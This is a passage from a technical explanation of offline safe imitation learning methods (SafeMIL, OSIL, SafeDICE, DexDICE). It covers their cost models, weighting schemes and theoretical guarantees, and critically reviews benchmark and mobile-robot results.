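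In SafeMIL the examples are trajectories, and the positive ones are safe. A bag drawn from the unsafe set contains no safe trajectory, while a large bag from the unlabelled set almost certainly contains one. Each training round has four steps:

1. Draw $K$ trajectories from the unsafe set and $K$ from the unlabelled set, allowing repeats.
2. Use a neural network $\hat c$ to give every step a cost between 0 and 1, and calculate each bag's score, which is the average total cost of its trajectories.
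3. Adjust the network so that the unsafe bag scores higher than the unlabelled one.
4. Update the policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data, giving less weight to trajectories with a high estimated cost.

The score of a bag $B$ is

$$S(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one should rank above the other. With $S_n$ for the unsafe bag and $S_u$ for the unlabelled bag, the loss is

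$$L=-\log\frac{e^{S_n}}{e^{S_n}+e^{S_u}}.$$

If $S_n=2$ and $S_u=1$, the model gives the correct order a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

Training can identify the steps to blame, even though the bags don't mark them, because the network has to give the same cost to the same state and action wherever they occur. Steps that are equally common in both sets raise both scores equally, so increasing their cost doesn't reduce the loss. Increasing the cost of steps that are more common in the unsafe set does reduce it, even if the steps are harmless, such as those along the north wall.

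Burnwal and colleagues fill the bags with short stretches of trajectories, five steps long for velocity tasks and ten for navigation. Many stretches from an unsafe trajectory contain no violation, so averaging over a large bag is essential. On PointGoal1, the unsafe trajectories average 88 unsafe steps in 1,000, so a bag of 128 ten-step stretches contains about 113 unsafe steps. If half the unlabelled trajectories are safe, an unlabelled bag of the same size contains about 64.

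The weight of a trajectory in the cloning step is

$$w(\tau)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr),$$

with $\beta=0.5$ in the experiments. A trajectory with an estimated total of 0.5 has a weight of 0.37, and one with a total of 2 has a weight of 0.018, so the policy mostly ignores the second.

The discount factor is 0.99, so a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same cost at the start. If the code applies the formula to whole episodes, a drive that goes wrong only in its second half may keep nearly all its weight. Weighting each step by $1-\hat c(s,a)$ avoids this problem, and Burnwal and colleagues found that it performed about as well on the two tasks where they tried it.

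### How large does a bag have to be?

If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, the probability that a bag of $K$ contains at least one is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

If 10% of trajectories are safe, the probability that a bag contains at least one safe trajectory is 0.57 for a bag of 8 and 0.999 for a bag of 64. Burnwal and colleagues state that the unsafe bag has the higher score with the same probability, provided all unsafe trajectories have similar costs.

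Without this assumption, one safe trajectory may not be enough to bring an unlabelled bag's average cost below that of an unsafe bag. Suppose half the unsafe trajectories cost 100 and half cost 300, while safe ones cost 10. An unsafe bag of two might contain two trajectories that cost 100, for an average of 100. An unlabelled bag might contain a safe trajectory and one that costs 300, for an average of 155. The table shows how often the unsafe bag has the higher true average cost when 10% of the unlabelled trajectories are safe.

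| Bag size | Equal unsafe costs (the formula) | Unsafe costs of 100 or 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| 128 | Above 0.999 | 0.93 |

Bags of 128, the size used in the main experiments, would still be in the right order most of the time, and the loss can tolerate some wrong comparisons. The assumption fails more seriously if the labelled accidents are milder than the unlabelled ones. If the unsafe set averages a cost of 40 while the unlabelled set averages 181, the loss trains the network to favour the wrong behaviour, and larger bags make the wrong order more likely. This problem could not appear in the experiments because the unsafe trajectories in both sets came from the same top quarter of costs.

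In the bag-size tests on Swimmer, safety improved as bags grew and then levelled off. On PointGoal1, bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better than expected, so bag size seems to matter little there.

### OSIL: adding a cost critic

SafeMIL can only select which recorded trajectories to copy, while OSIL also penalises the policy's own actions if they are likely to lead to unsafe behaviour later. OSIL's unlabelled set may include trajectories of intermediate cost.

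Its cost model has two parts. An *encoder* turns each state and action into a vector of length 1, and a linear layer turns the vector into a cost between 0 and 1. The encoder trains with a *contrastive loss*, which pulls some pairs of vectors together and pushes others apart. For steps $t$ and $t'$ in the same five-step stretch, with vectors $z_t$ and $z_{t'}$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_t^\top z_{t'}/\eta)}{\sum_k\exp(z_t^\top z_k/\eta)},$$

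where the sum covers the steps in the training batch and $\eta=0.1$. Minimising it makes neighbouring steps similar. The last steps before a hazard zone may then have vectors like those inside it, and so receive some of the cost. When Burnwal and colleagues removed this loss, the policies became less safe on every task except Swimmer.

OSIL also trains its cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss, but it compares single stretches instead of bags. It always treats the stretch from the unsafe set as having a higher cost than the one from the unlabelled set, which is sometimes wrong because the unlabelled set also contains high-cost trajectories. The average cost of the unsafe trajectories is about five times that of the unlabelled ones on Walker2d, but only 1.4 times on Swimmer.

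Next, a *cost critic* estimates the total future cost of an action. Its target for a recorded step is

$$y=\tilde c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_{\tilde c}\bigl(s',\pi(s')\bigr),$$

where $\tilde c$ is the learned cost and $s'$ is the next state. Turning towards a hazard zone two metres away costs nothing at that moment, but the critic can learn that costs usually follow. One weakness is that $\pi(s')$ may be an action that nobody took in the recorded state, in which case the critic has to extrapolate.

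### Replacing the missing reward

OSIL has a learned cost but no reward to set against it. Its substitute is the assumption that the unlabelled trajectories already have high returns. Let $\pi_U$ be the policy that produced them. Burnwal and colleagues prove a limit on how much return any other policy $\pi$ can lose:

$$J_r(\pi_U)-J_r(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\epsilon\sqrt{D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J_r$ is expected discounted return, and $\epsilon$ is the most a single action can change the expected return from a state. $D$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the state where they differ most. So a policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour in every state can't lose much return.

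The bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side equals $200\epsilon\sqrt{D}$. If $\epsilon=0.5$ and $D=0.01$, the bound allows a loss of 10 points, but the unlabelled drives on PointGoal1 have a discounted return of only about 2, assuming they earn reward at a steady rate.

OSIL also replaces the largest difference with the average over recorded states, which ordinary behaviour cloning can minimise. The policy may then differ a lot from the recorded behaviour in rare states. Burnwal and colleagues consider this acceptable because the agent seldom visits these states, but they may be the ones that matter for safety.

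The resulting policy loss is

$$L_\pi=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\bigr].$$

The first term is behaviour cloning, and the second penalises actions for which the critic predicts a high cost. Here $\alpha$ is the penalty weight, not the share of safe trajectories. The state $s_0$ is presumably the first in each sampled stretch, because if it were only the first state of an episode, the penalty would not directly affect later actions.

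The penalty weight adapts during training:

$$\alpha=\frac{\bar\alpha}{\text{average of }\exp\bigl(Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,a_0)-Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\bigr)}.$$

The adaptive weight $\alpha$ rises to about 2.7 times its base value $\bar\alpha$ if the policy's actions all have a cost one unit higher than the recorded ones, and falls to 0.37 times $\bar\alpha$ if their cost is one unit lower. On PointCircle2, the adaptive weight gave safer policies than a fixed one, although the results were still sensitive to $\bar\alpha$.

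OSIL starts from a constrained problem with a cost limit, but the limit doesn't appear in the final loss. An engineer therefore can't set a limit, such as an average cost below 25, and can only raise $\bar\alpha$ and test the result. Choosing $\bar\alpha$ well requires an independent way to measure safety.

### Results on six tasks

SafeMIL and OSIL were tested on the same six DSRL tasks, with five seeds and a million training steps each. Using the sets of 50 unsafe-labelled and 200 unlabelled trajectories described earlier, Burnwal and colleagues compared SafeMIL with plain cloning of the unlabelled data and three methods that reweight it:

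- SafeDICE estimates how often a safe policy would visit each state and action.
- DWBC-NU weights steps with a classifier trained to separate the two sets.
- T-REX-WBC learns a reward that ranks unlabelled trajectories above unsafe ones, and uses it to weight individual steps.

Each cell in the table gives the return, the average cost and the average cost in the worst 20% of runs. A return of 1 equals the reference policy's return, and both costs are differences from that policy's costs.

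| Task | SafeMIL | Plain cloning | Comparison method with the lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d velocity | 0.99 / 1.2 / 7.0 | 0.97 / 14.7 / 61.1 | SafeDICE: 0.97 / 6.9 / 28.9 |
| Swimmer velocity | 0.87 / 10.2 / 56.5 | 0.87 / 89.8 / 222.0 | T-REX-WBC: 0.80 / 60.4 / 180.7 |
| Ant velocity | 0.95 / 0.9 / 5.3 | 1.00 / 38.5 / 128.1 | T-REX-WBC: 0.99 / 25.7 / 99.0 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.94 / 39.2 / 106.5 | 1.08 / 83.4 / 227.0 | T-REX-WBC: 0.88 / 4.8 / 28.1 |
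| PointGoal1 | 1.46 / 5.6 / 40.7 | 1.70 / 10.3 / 49.0 | Plain cloning |
| PointButton1 | 0.95 / −10.3 / 97.2 | 1.02 / −10.7 / 85.5 | DWBC-NU: 1.14 / −15.4 / 69.7 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest method on the three velocity tasks, and it lost little return. Its results on the navigation tasks were weaker. On PointCircle2, T-REX-WBC had about an eighth of SafeMIL's cost, with a slightly lower return. T-REX-WBC also learns from comparisons between the two sets but doesn't use bags, so bags evidently don't always help.

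On PointButton1, SafeMIL had the highest average cost and the highest worst-run cost of all five methods, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its average cost was 10.3 below the reference policy's, but its worst runs were 97.2 above the reference, so a robot with this policy would look safe on average and still have some episodes with very high cost. On PointGoal1, SafeMIL had the lowest average cost, but its advantage over plain cloning in the worst runs was within the margin of error.

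Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a median 3.7-fold improvement in cost over the best comparison method. That figure depends heavily on the zero point of the cost scale, which is set by the reference policy's cost. On Ant, SafeMIL's cost was about 30 times lower than T-REX-WBC's, but if the reference policy's cost had been 10 points lower, the same two policies would have differed by a factor of about three.

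For OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues used every DSRL trajectory above 50% in reward as unlabelled data, whatever its cost. They drew the 50 unsafe examples from those also in the top 30% for cost. Across the six tasks, OSIL's normalised cost was nearly 2.8 times lower than that of the best comparison method, with similar returns. The advantage was small on Walker2d, where most methods were already safe. SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning on most tasks.

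These experiments don't show whether OSIL is better than SafeMIL, because the OSIL comparison doesn't include SafeMIL and the two papers use different data and reference policies.

### Does the learned cost match the true cost?

Burnwal and colleagues checked OSIL's cost model in two ways. They first compared its estimate of each unlabelled trajectory's total cost with the true total. The estimates followed the true costs well on Walker2d, Ant and PointCircle2, but only partly on Swimmer, PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They then retrained the policies using the true cost instead of the learned one.

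| Task | Did the model recover total costs? | Effect of using the learned cost instead of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, Ant | Yes | Almost none |
| Swimmer | Partly | Almost none |
| PointCircle2 | Yes | Worse performance |
| PointGoal1, PointButton1 | Partly | Low cost, but lower return |

Accurate estimates of total cost were neither necessary nor sufficient for a good policy. On PointCircle2, the model could distinguish high-cost trajectories from low-cost ones, yet the policy still did worse than with the true cost. This may be because the model assigned cost to the wrong steps, since many ways of dividing cost among steps give the same total. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, the lower return suggests that the model also penalised harmless steps.

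Low and colleagues tested more directly how their own method divides blame among the steps of a trajectory. The learned cost usually peaked near the moment when the true total cost crossed the limit, and was low on steps with no true cost. Unlike OSIL, their model had checkpoint labels that narrowed down when each violation occurred.

Burnwal and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels on PointCircle2 by replacing 20% of the unsafe examples with trajectories from the unlabelled set. OSIL remained safer than the comparison methods, though its performance declined steadily as they raised the share replaced from 0 to 50%. This is a fairly mild error, because the unlabelled trajectories on this task have an average cost of 130, so many of the replacements were probably unsafe anyway. Random replacement also doesn't reproduce the errors of a person who consistently overlooks one kind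 of danger.

### What the recordings must contain

OSIL, like SafeMIL, needs unlabelled trajectories that mostly do the task well, because neither method can distinguish a fast drive from a slow one. If slow drives are common in the unlabelled data and rare among the unsafe examples, the cost model may even assign a high cost to driving fast.

The unsafe examples should also succeed at the task. Burnwal and colleagues repeated the PointCircle2 and PointGoal1 experiments with unsafe examples that had low returns as well as high costs, and unlabelled data that covered the full range of returns and costs. None of the methods learned a safe policy. A robot can earn a low return by standing still, circling or driving away from the goal, and a small set of examples can't cover both these behaviours and the dangerous ones. Real accident records may often have this problem, because a crash usually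 ends the task.

Enough of the unlabelled trajectories must also be safe. In SafeMIL, the expected gap between the two bags is the share of unlabelled trajectories that are safe multiplied by the difference in cost between unsafe and safe ones. If none are safe, the gap is zero and the policy has nothing safe to copy. OSIL's critic can move the policy away from the recorded actions, but the cloning term pulls it back towards them.

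Finally, the unsafe set has to cover the different ways of failing. Suppose all the labelled accidents involve hazard zones on the floor, while some of the unlabelled drives hit a moving obstacle. These collisions are then more common in the unlabelled set, so the comparison lowers their estimated cost, and the policy may learn that they are safe. Burnwal and colleagues warn that an agent may not avoid unsafe behaviour that is missing from the examples. OSIL's safety got worse when they gave it fewer unsafe trajectories. An online method can request labels when its policy starts to fail in a new way, but an offline one needs somebody to have already recorded and labelled that failure.

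## Reweighting mixed demonstrations towards safe behaviour

SafeMIL learns a cost function, uses it to weight each recorded trajectory and clones the weighted data. DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods also end in weighted cloning, but most don't need a cost function. They compare how often the recorded drivers took a step with how often the desired kind of policy would take it. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) traces the technique to 2019 work on estimating a policy's visits from other policies' data.

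### Visits and weights

The *stationary distribution* of a policy is the occupancy measure that GAIL tries to match, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that it gives each step's share of all discounted visits and the shares add up to 1. If $d_U$ is the distribution of the unlabelled data and $d$ is the distribution of the desired policy, each recorded step gets the weight

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}, \qquad\text{and the cloning loss is}\qquad L=-\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\bigl[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr].$$

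Reweighting counts a step double if the desired policy takes it twice as often as the recorded drivers do. It cannot add steps that are missing from the data.

The difficulty is finding $d$, because not every set of shares belongs to a possible policy. A robot can't be in the middle of the room more often than it starts or arrives there. The *flow constraint* expresses this for every state $s$:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{x,u}P(s\mid x,u)\,d(x,u)+(1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s),$$

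where $P(s\mid x,u)$ is the probability that action $u$ in state $x$ leads to $s$, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. *OLLIE* (2024) points out that shares counted from a finite set of expert recordings typically break this constraint. DICE methods therefore look for the valid distribution closest to a target.

### A three-state example

Suppose the wheeled robot can leave its start by a shortcut through a hazard zone or by a detour over clear floor. From either place, its next step returns it to the start. Half the recorded drives use the shortcut. With $\gamma=0.5$, the start accounts for two thirds of discounted visits, since $0.5+0.5\times\tfrac13=\tfrac23$.

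| Step | Share in the recorded data | Share if the robot always takes the detour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, take the detour | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| At the start, take the shortcut | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| On clear floor, return | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2 |
| In the hazard zone, return | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Cloning the data with these weights gives a policy that always takes the detour.

The flow constraint matters when the evidence identifies only the hazard zone and not the turn that leads there. If a learner cuts the weight of the steps inside the zone to a tenth and leaves the other weights unchanged, the cloned policy still takes the shortcut half the time, because it learns what to do at the start only from steps recorded there.

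DICE instead treats the adjusted shares as a target $q$ and finds the valid distribution with the lowest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\log\frac{d(s,a)}{q(s,a)}.$$

The probability of taking the shortcut then falls from 50% to 32%. If the target for the hazard zone is zero, this probability falls to zero, as in the table.

In a real task, a network $\nu(s)$ passes this information backwards. It supplies one multiplier for the flow constraint in each state, and the best weights are

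$$w(s,a)=e^{A(s,a)-1},\qquad A(s,a)=\log\frac{q(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

The network works much like a value function. A low $\nu$ in the hazard zone reduces the weight of the turn towards it.

### SafeDICE: subtracting the unsafe drives

Like SafeMIL, *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) starts from a few trajectories labelled unsafe and many unlabelled ones. Rewarding the policy for moving away from the unsafe distribution can make training unstable, because KL divergence has no upper limit. ContraDICE, the method in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025), does use such a reward, but balances it with labelled good demonstrations.

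SafeDICE assumes that the unlabelled data are a mixture of safe and unsafe driving, with an unsafe share of $\alpha$. Rearranging the mixture gives the safe part:

$$d_U=(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{safe}}+\alpha\, d_{\text{unsafe}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_U-\alpha\, d_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the three-state example, $\alpha$ is one half. The unsafe driver's shares are 2/3 for turning into the shortcut and 1/3 for the hazard zone. Subtracting half of each from the recorded data removes both steps, and dividing the rest by one half gives the shares of the robot that always takes the detour.

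Nobody knows $\alpha$ in advance, and too large a value produces negative shares. Jang and colleagues therefore choose the largest value that avoids them:

$$\hat\alpha=\min_{s,a}\frac{d_U(s,a)}{d_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}.$$

This estimate is exact if the unsafe drivers take some step that the safe ones never take. If the safe drivers also used the shortcut in a tenth of their runs, $\hat\alpha$ would be 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the subtraction would remove the shortcut altogether, an error of 10% of visits in the cautious direction.

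A theorem in the paper bounds the error by $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest ratio of safe to unsafe visits. In this example $\epsilon=0.1$, so the bound is 9.1%, but the actual error is larger. The proof has a sign mistake in the expansion of $1-\hat\alpha$, and correcting it gives a bound of $\epsilon$. The practical conclusion still holds because the error is small when the safe and unsafe drivers behave very differently somewhere.

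The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier $c(s,a)$ to distinguish unsafe-labelled steps from unlabelled ones. The ratio $d_U/d_{\text{unsafe}}$ is then $1/c-1$.
2. Set $\hat\alpha$ to the smallest such ratio in the unlabelled data, minus 0.00001.
3. Use the subtracted distribution as the target $q$, and train $\nu$.
4. Clone the unlabelled data with the resulting weights.

The second step relies on the classifier's most extreme output. If the classifier is 99% certain that a single unlabelled step is unsafe, $\hat\alpha$ can be at most about 0.01, whatever the true share. SafeDICE then subtracts almost nothing and behaves much like plain cloning. A penalty on sharp changes in the classifier's output makes this less likely, but it could partly explain why SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning in the OSIL experiments. In Jang and colleagues' own test on a walking task, the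 automatic choice did better than any of nine fixed values from 0 to 0.8.

The mixture assumption also requires the labelled accidents to resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose half the unlabelled drives are safe, a quarter cross the hazard zone and a quarter hit a moving obstacle, but 80% of the labelled accidents involve the hazard zone. Then $\hat\alpha$ is 0.31. The subtraction removes all the hazard-zone drives, but the share of collisions rises from 25% to 27%. Jang and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch on a small grid with two unsafe routes, and their policy avoided both. This is better than the arithmetic suggests, so the outcome probably depends on the proportions and the layout.

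### How much safer SafeDICE made the policies

The main experiments used three simulated bodies from the Real-World RL suite and two Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot. Jang and colleagues trained one agent to respect the constraint and another to ignore it, then mixed their trajectories. The learner received between 10 and 80 trajectories labelled unsafe and between 2,000 and 5,000 unlabelled ones. The table gives, over five training runs, the average cost and the share of episodes that violated the limit.

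| Task | Safe agent's cost | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE, with true rewards and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72 | 184 / 48% | 155 / 34% | 98 / 6% |
| Walker | 56 | 152 / 22% | 69 / 0% | 78 / 1% |
| Quadruped | 97 | 178 / 38% | 148 / 24% | 130 / 16% |
| Goal | 14 | 51 / 38% | 39 / 21% | 49 / 32% |
| Button | 12 | 98 / 49% | 71 / 30% | 111 / 58% |

SafeDICE had a lower average cost than plain cloning on every task, and than the three other imitation methods in the comparison. It also did better than COptiDICE on three tasks, although COptiDICE had a reward and cost label for every step.

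SafeDICE is meant to recover the safe agent's behaviour, but it came close only on Walker, where it removed 87% of the gap between plain cloning and the safe agent. On the other four tasks it removed 26% to 37%. On Cartpole, its worst tenth of runs was no safer than plain cloning's, partly because some starting positions make a violation unavoidable.

Return barely changed except on Button, where it fell from 89% to 71% of the reference score. The safe agent there was much slower, with a return of 8.3 against 21.9 for the unsafe one. SafeDICE has no way to keep the fast agent's useful behaviour while rejecting its violations.

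### DexDICE: fast driving inside a cautious region

DexDICE, the 2026 method of Seo and colleagues, uses the separate cautious and fast demonstrators from the first section to address this problem. Let $d_S$ be the cautious driver's distribution and $d_P$ the fast driver's. DexDICE solves

$$\min_d D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S)$$

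and the flow constraint. The *support*, written supp, is the set of steps that a driver ever takes. The policy may use any step in the cautious driver's support, however rarely the cautious driver took it.

The earlier method DemoDICE matches distributions instead. In the version closest to DexDICE, it minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P)+\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_S)$, where $\alpha$ is now a penalty weight. Suppose the robot makes one choice between crawling round the hazard, driving round it briskly and cutting through:

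| Choice | Cautious driver | Fast driver | Matching with α = 1 | Matching with α = 0.1 | Support constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl round | 90% | 5% | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| Drive round briskly | 10% | 45% | 50% | 86% | 90% |
| Cut through | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three solutions avoid the hazard. Matching also copies some of the cautious driver's slowness. The amount depends on the penalty weight and is small at a weight of 0.1.

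Seo and colleagues tested both approaches on an 11-by-11 grid where they could calculate exact solutions. They tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 and kept the solution with the highest return among those that met the cost limit, if any did. Matching still lost return when the cautious demonstrations were poor, while the support constraint kept return high and cost low throughout. The support constraint's advantage therefore doesn't come only from a badly chosen weight, at least when the learner knows all the distributions exactly.

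To solve the problem from data, DexDICE rewrites the support constraint as a requirement that all visits fall inside the cautious region. If $\mathbb{1}_S(s,a)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the requirement is $\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{1}_S(s,a)\,d(s,a)=1$. A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces it, which leads to

$$A(s,a)=\log\frac{d_P(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}_S(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s),$$

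$$\min_{\nu,\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\bigl[e^{A(s,a)-1}\bigr]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[\nu(s)]-\lambda .$$

This second expression, the *dual objective*, needs only stored transitions and starting states, so the robot doesn't have to act during training. As in SafeDICE, $e^{A-1}$ is the cloning weight. A step inside the region gets $e^\lambda$ times the weight of an otherwise identical step outside, or about 148 times when $\lambda=5$.

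However, an exponential never reaches zero, so unsafe steps keep some weight for any finite $\lambda$. DICE variants that use the χ² divergence instead can set weights to exactly zero, as *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* shows.

### Drawing the boundary

The cautious region must also be estimated from data. DexDICE trains two classifiers, one to distinguish cautious steps from unlabelled ones and the other to distinguish fast steps from unlabelled ones. The first classifier's score estimates $d_S/d_U$, and a threshold on this score defines the cautious region.

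DexDICE sets the threshold at the $\kappa$-quantile of the cautious driver's scores. With 10,000 cautious steps and $\kappa=0.01$, the threshold is the hundredth-lowest score, and DexDICE rejects the 99 steps below it (assuming no ties). A larger $\kappa$ makes the region smaller. DexDICE doesn't have to estimate what share of the unlabelled data is safe. If those data are a mixture of the cautious distribution and an unsafe one, ranking steps by $d_S/d_U$ gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of cautious to unsafe visits.

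Seo and colleagues compared their classifier with four standard outlier-detection methods that use only the cautious demonstrations. Their classifier was the most accurate on 8 of 11 tasks. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a safe example above an unsafe one, ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while random guessing would score 0.5. Even at 0.95, the classifier ranks some unsafe examples above safe ones.

### A guarantee of zero unsafe visits

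Seo and colleagues prove that a policy confined to the estimated region takes no unsafe steps at all, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here an unsafe step is one that appears in the unlabelled data but that the cautious driver never takes. The proof needs these conditions:

- Every step in the cautious driver's support is truly safe.
- The $n$ cautious steps that set the threshold are independent samples of that driver's behaviour.
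- With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the classifier's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal score for every state and action.
- The policy takes only steps that occur in the unlabelled distribution, and none of its weights exceeds some fixed limit.
- The steps that the cautious driver takes reasonably often have ideal scores of at least $\mu$, where $\mu>2\varepsilon$.
- The quantile satisfies $\kappa>\kappa_0+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the share of cautious steps with ideal scores of $\mu$ or less.

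An ideal classifier gives every unsafe step a score of zero, because the cautious driver never takes it. The trained classifier is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so it scores these steps at $\varepsilon$ or below. The last two conditions put the threshold above $\varepsilon$, so the region contains no unsafe steps.

The conditions are hard to meet. For 95% confidence with $\kappa=0.01$, the last condition needs more than 18,000 independent cautious steps, even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. The benchmark experiments used this $\kappa$ with ten cautious trajectories, which provide 10,000 steps if each episode lasts 1,000. Successive steps of one drive are also far from independent.

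The first condition also fails on the benchmark. Seo and colleagues counted a trajectory as safe if its total cost was below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, so even the cautious data may contain dozens of unsafe steps.

The classifier condition is also hard to meet because a neural network's output changes gradually, so it can't jump from a high score just outside a hazard zone to zero just inside. The conditions can hold only if the cautious driver visits places less often the closer they are to the boundary.

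### From the ideal policy to the trained one

The theorem covers a policy that never leaves the estimated region, which weighted cloning doesn't produce. DexDICE trains a Gaussian policy, which outputs a mean action and a spread around it. A Gaussian gives some probability to every range of actions, including those outside the region. The policy's mean action can also fall outside the region when the network fits the data imperfectly or averages two distinct manoeuvres.

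Seo and colleagues measured how often this happens on six tasks. On average, 14.9% of the actions were outside the estimated region, rising to 38% on HalfCheetah. They then added an *action projection*, which adjusts each proposed action in small steps to raise the classifier's score, stopping when the score passes the threshold or the search reaches its attempt limit.

Projection reduced the average share of outside actions to 0.9%. Normalised cost fell from 0.45 to 0.36 and return from 0.65 to 0.62. Projection can't restore the guarantee, because the robot may reach a state where no action passes the threshold, and even when one does, the search may miss it.

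Staying inside the region also matters less on some tasks than on others. On HalfCheetah, projection cut the share of actions outside it from 38% to 0.07%, but the cost barely fell, from 0.26 to 0.25, so most of the actions it corrected were evidently harmless. On Hopper, the cost fell from 0.67 to 0.30.

### Results on 38 tasks

For the main comparison, Seo and colleagues sorted the DSRL trajectories by their recorded returns and costs. For each task, they drew ten cautious and ten fast trajectories and used the whole dataset as unlabelled data. A trajectory counted as fast if its return was above the 90th percentile of the safe trajectories' returns, whatever its cost. DexDICE used $\kappa=0.01$ throughout, and each result is an average over five seeds.

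The table shows the number of tasks on which each method met the cost limit. The last column counts the tasks on which each method had the highest return among those that met the limit. Near-ties count for more than one method, so the column adds up to more than 38.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium (21) | Bullet Safety Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | All (38) | Best safe method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 17 | 7 | 7 | 31 | 19 |
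| DemoDICE on cautious data | 18 | 5 | 9 | 32 | 9 |
| DemoDICE on unlabelled data | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| TraC with estimated labels | 14 | 6 | 9 | 29 | 9 |
| Cloning fast drives inside the region | 7 | 4 | 8 | 19 | 5 |
| Cloning all fast drives | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

DemoDICE trained on the cautious data met the limit on one more task overall than DexDICE, and was safe more often on both Safety Gymnasium and MetaDrive. Even cloning with a simple filter was safe on more MetaDrive tasks than DexDICE. But DexDICE had higher average returns. On MetaDrive it averaged 0.50, compared with 0.33 for DemoDICE on cautious data and 0.25 for filtered cloning. On Safety Gymnasium it averaged 0.37, compared with 0.27 for DemoDICE on cautious data.

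DexDICE was among the best safe methods on CarButton1, but its normalised return was only 0.04, so the robot accomplished almost nothing. DexDICE can be too cautious. On PointGoal1, its return was 0.35, while cloning the ten fast drives met the limit with a return of 0.57. Three of DexDICE's seven failures were on Circle tasks, including CarCircle2, where every method exceeded the limit.

DexDICE's results didn't depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the data. On six tasks, they varied the cost threshold for cautious trajectories from half to one and a half times the limit, and DexDICE always stayed within the limit. When they varied the return threshold for fast trajectories, it stayed within the limit in 27 of 30 cases. In separate tests, it became unreliable when it had only two cautious demonstrations.

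In an appendix, Seo and colleagues also compare DexDICE with SafeDICE, which met the cost limit on 18 of the 38 tasks. They attribute SafeDICE's failures to unsafe examples that covered too little of the possible unsafe behaviour. DexDICE met the limit on 36 tasks, but with the best $\kappa$ for each task, chosen after seeing the test returns and costs. With a fixed $\kappa$, it met the limit on 31, which is the fairer number to compare with SafeDICE's 18.

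The gap is still large, but it may come from the data as much as from the algorithm. SafeDICE learned from trajectories labelled unsafe, while DexDICE had examples of both cautious and fast driving, so an engineer who has only accident records can't use DexDICE.

### The mobile robot

The real-robot test used a four-wheeled SUMMIT-XL Steel, about 75 centimetres long. It can reach 3 metres per second, but Seo and colleagues limited it to 1.6. The policy received the robot's velocity, the position and direction of the goal, and the ten nearest laser distance readings. It output a velocity and a turning rate ten times a second. A run succeeded if the robot got within half a metre of the goal in 50 seconds without a collision.

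The training data were the 114 joystick episodes described in the first section, and each method was tested in ten runs past the two obstacles. The violation rate is the share of time steps when an obstacle was closer than 65 centimetres, slightly more than the robot's radius of 62 centimetres.

| Method | Successful runs | Average time to goal, successful runs | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
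| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |
| DemoDICE on unlabelled data | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| Cloning the cautious drives | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| FISOR-IL with estimated costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.89% |
| Cloning with a filter | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |

DexDICE was the only method that reached the goal every time and the only one with no violations. It took less than half as long as the policy cloned from cautious drives, which stalled in two runs.

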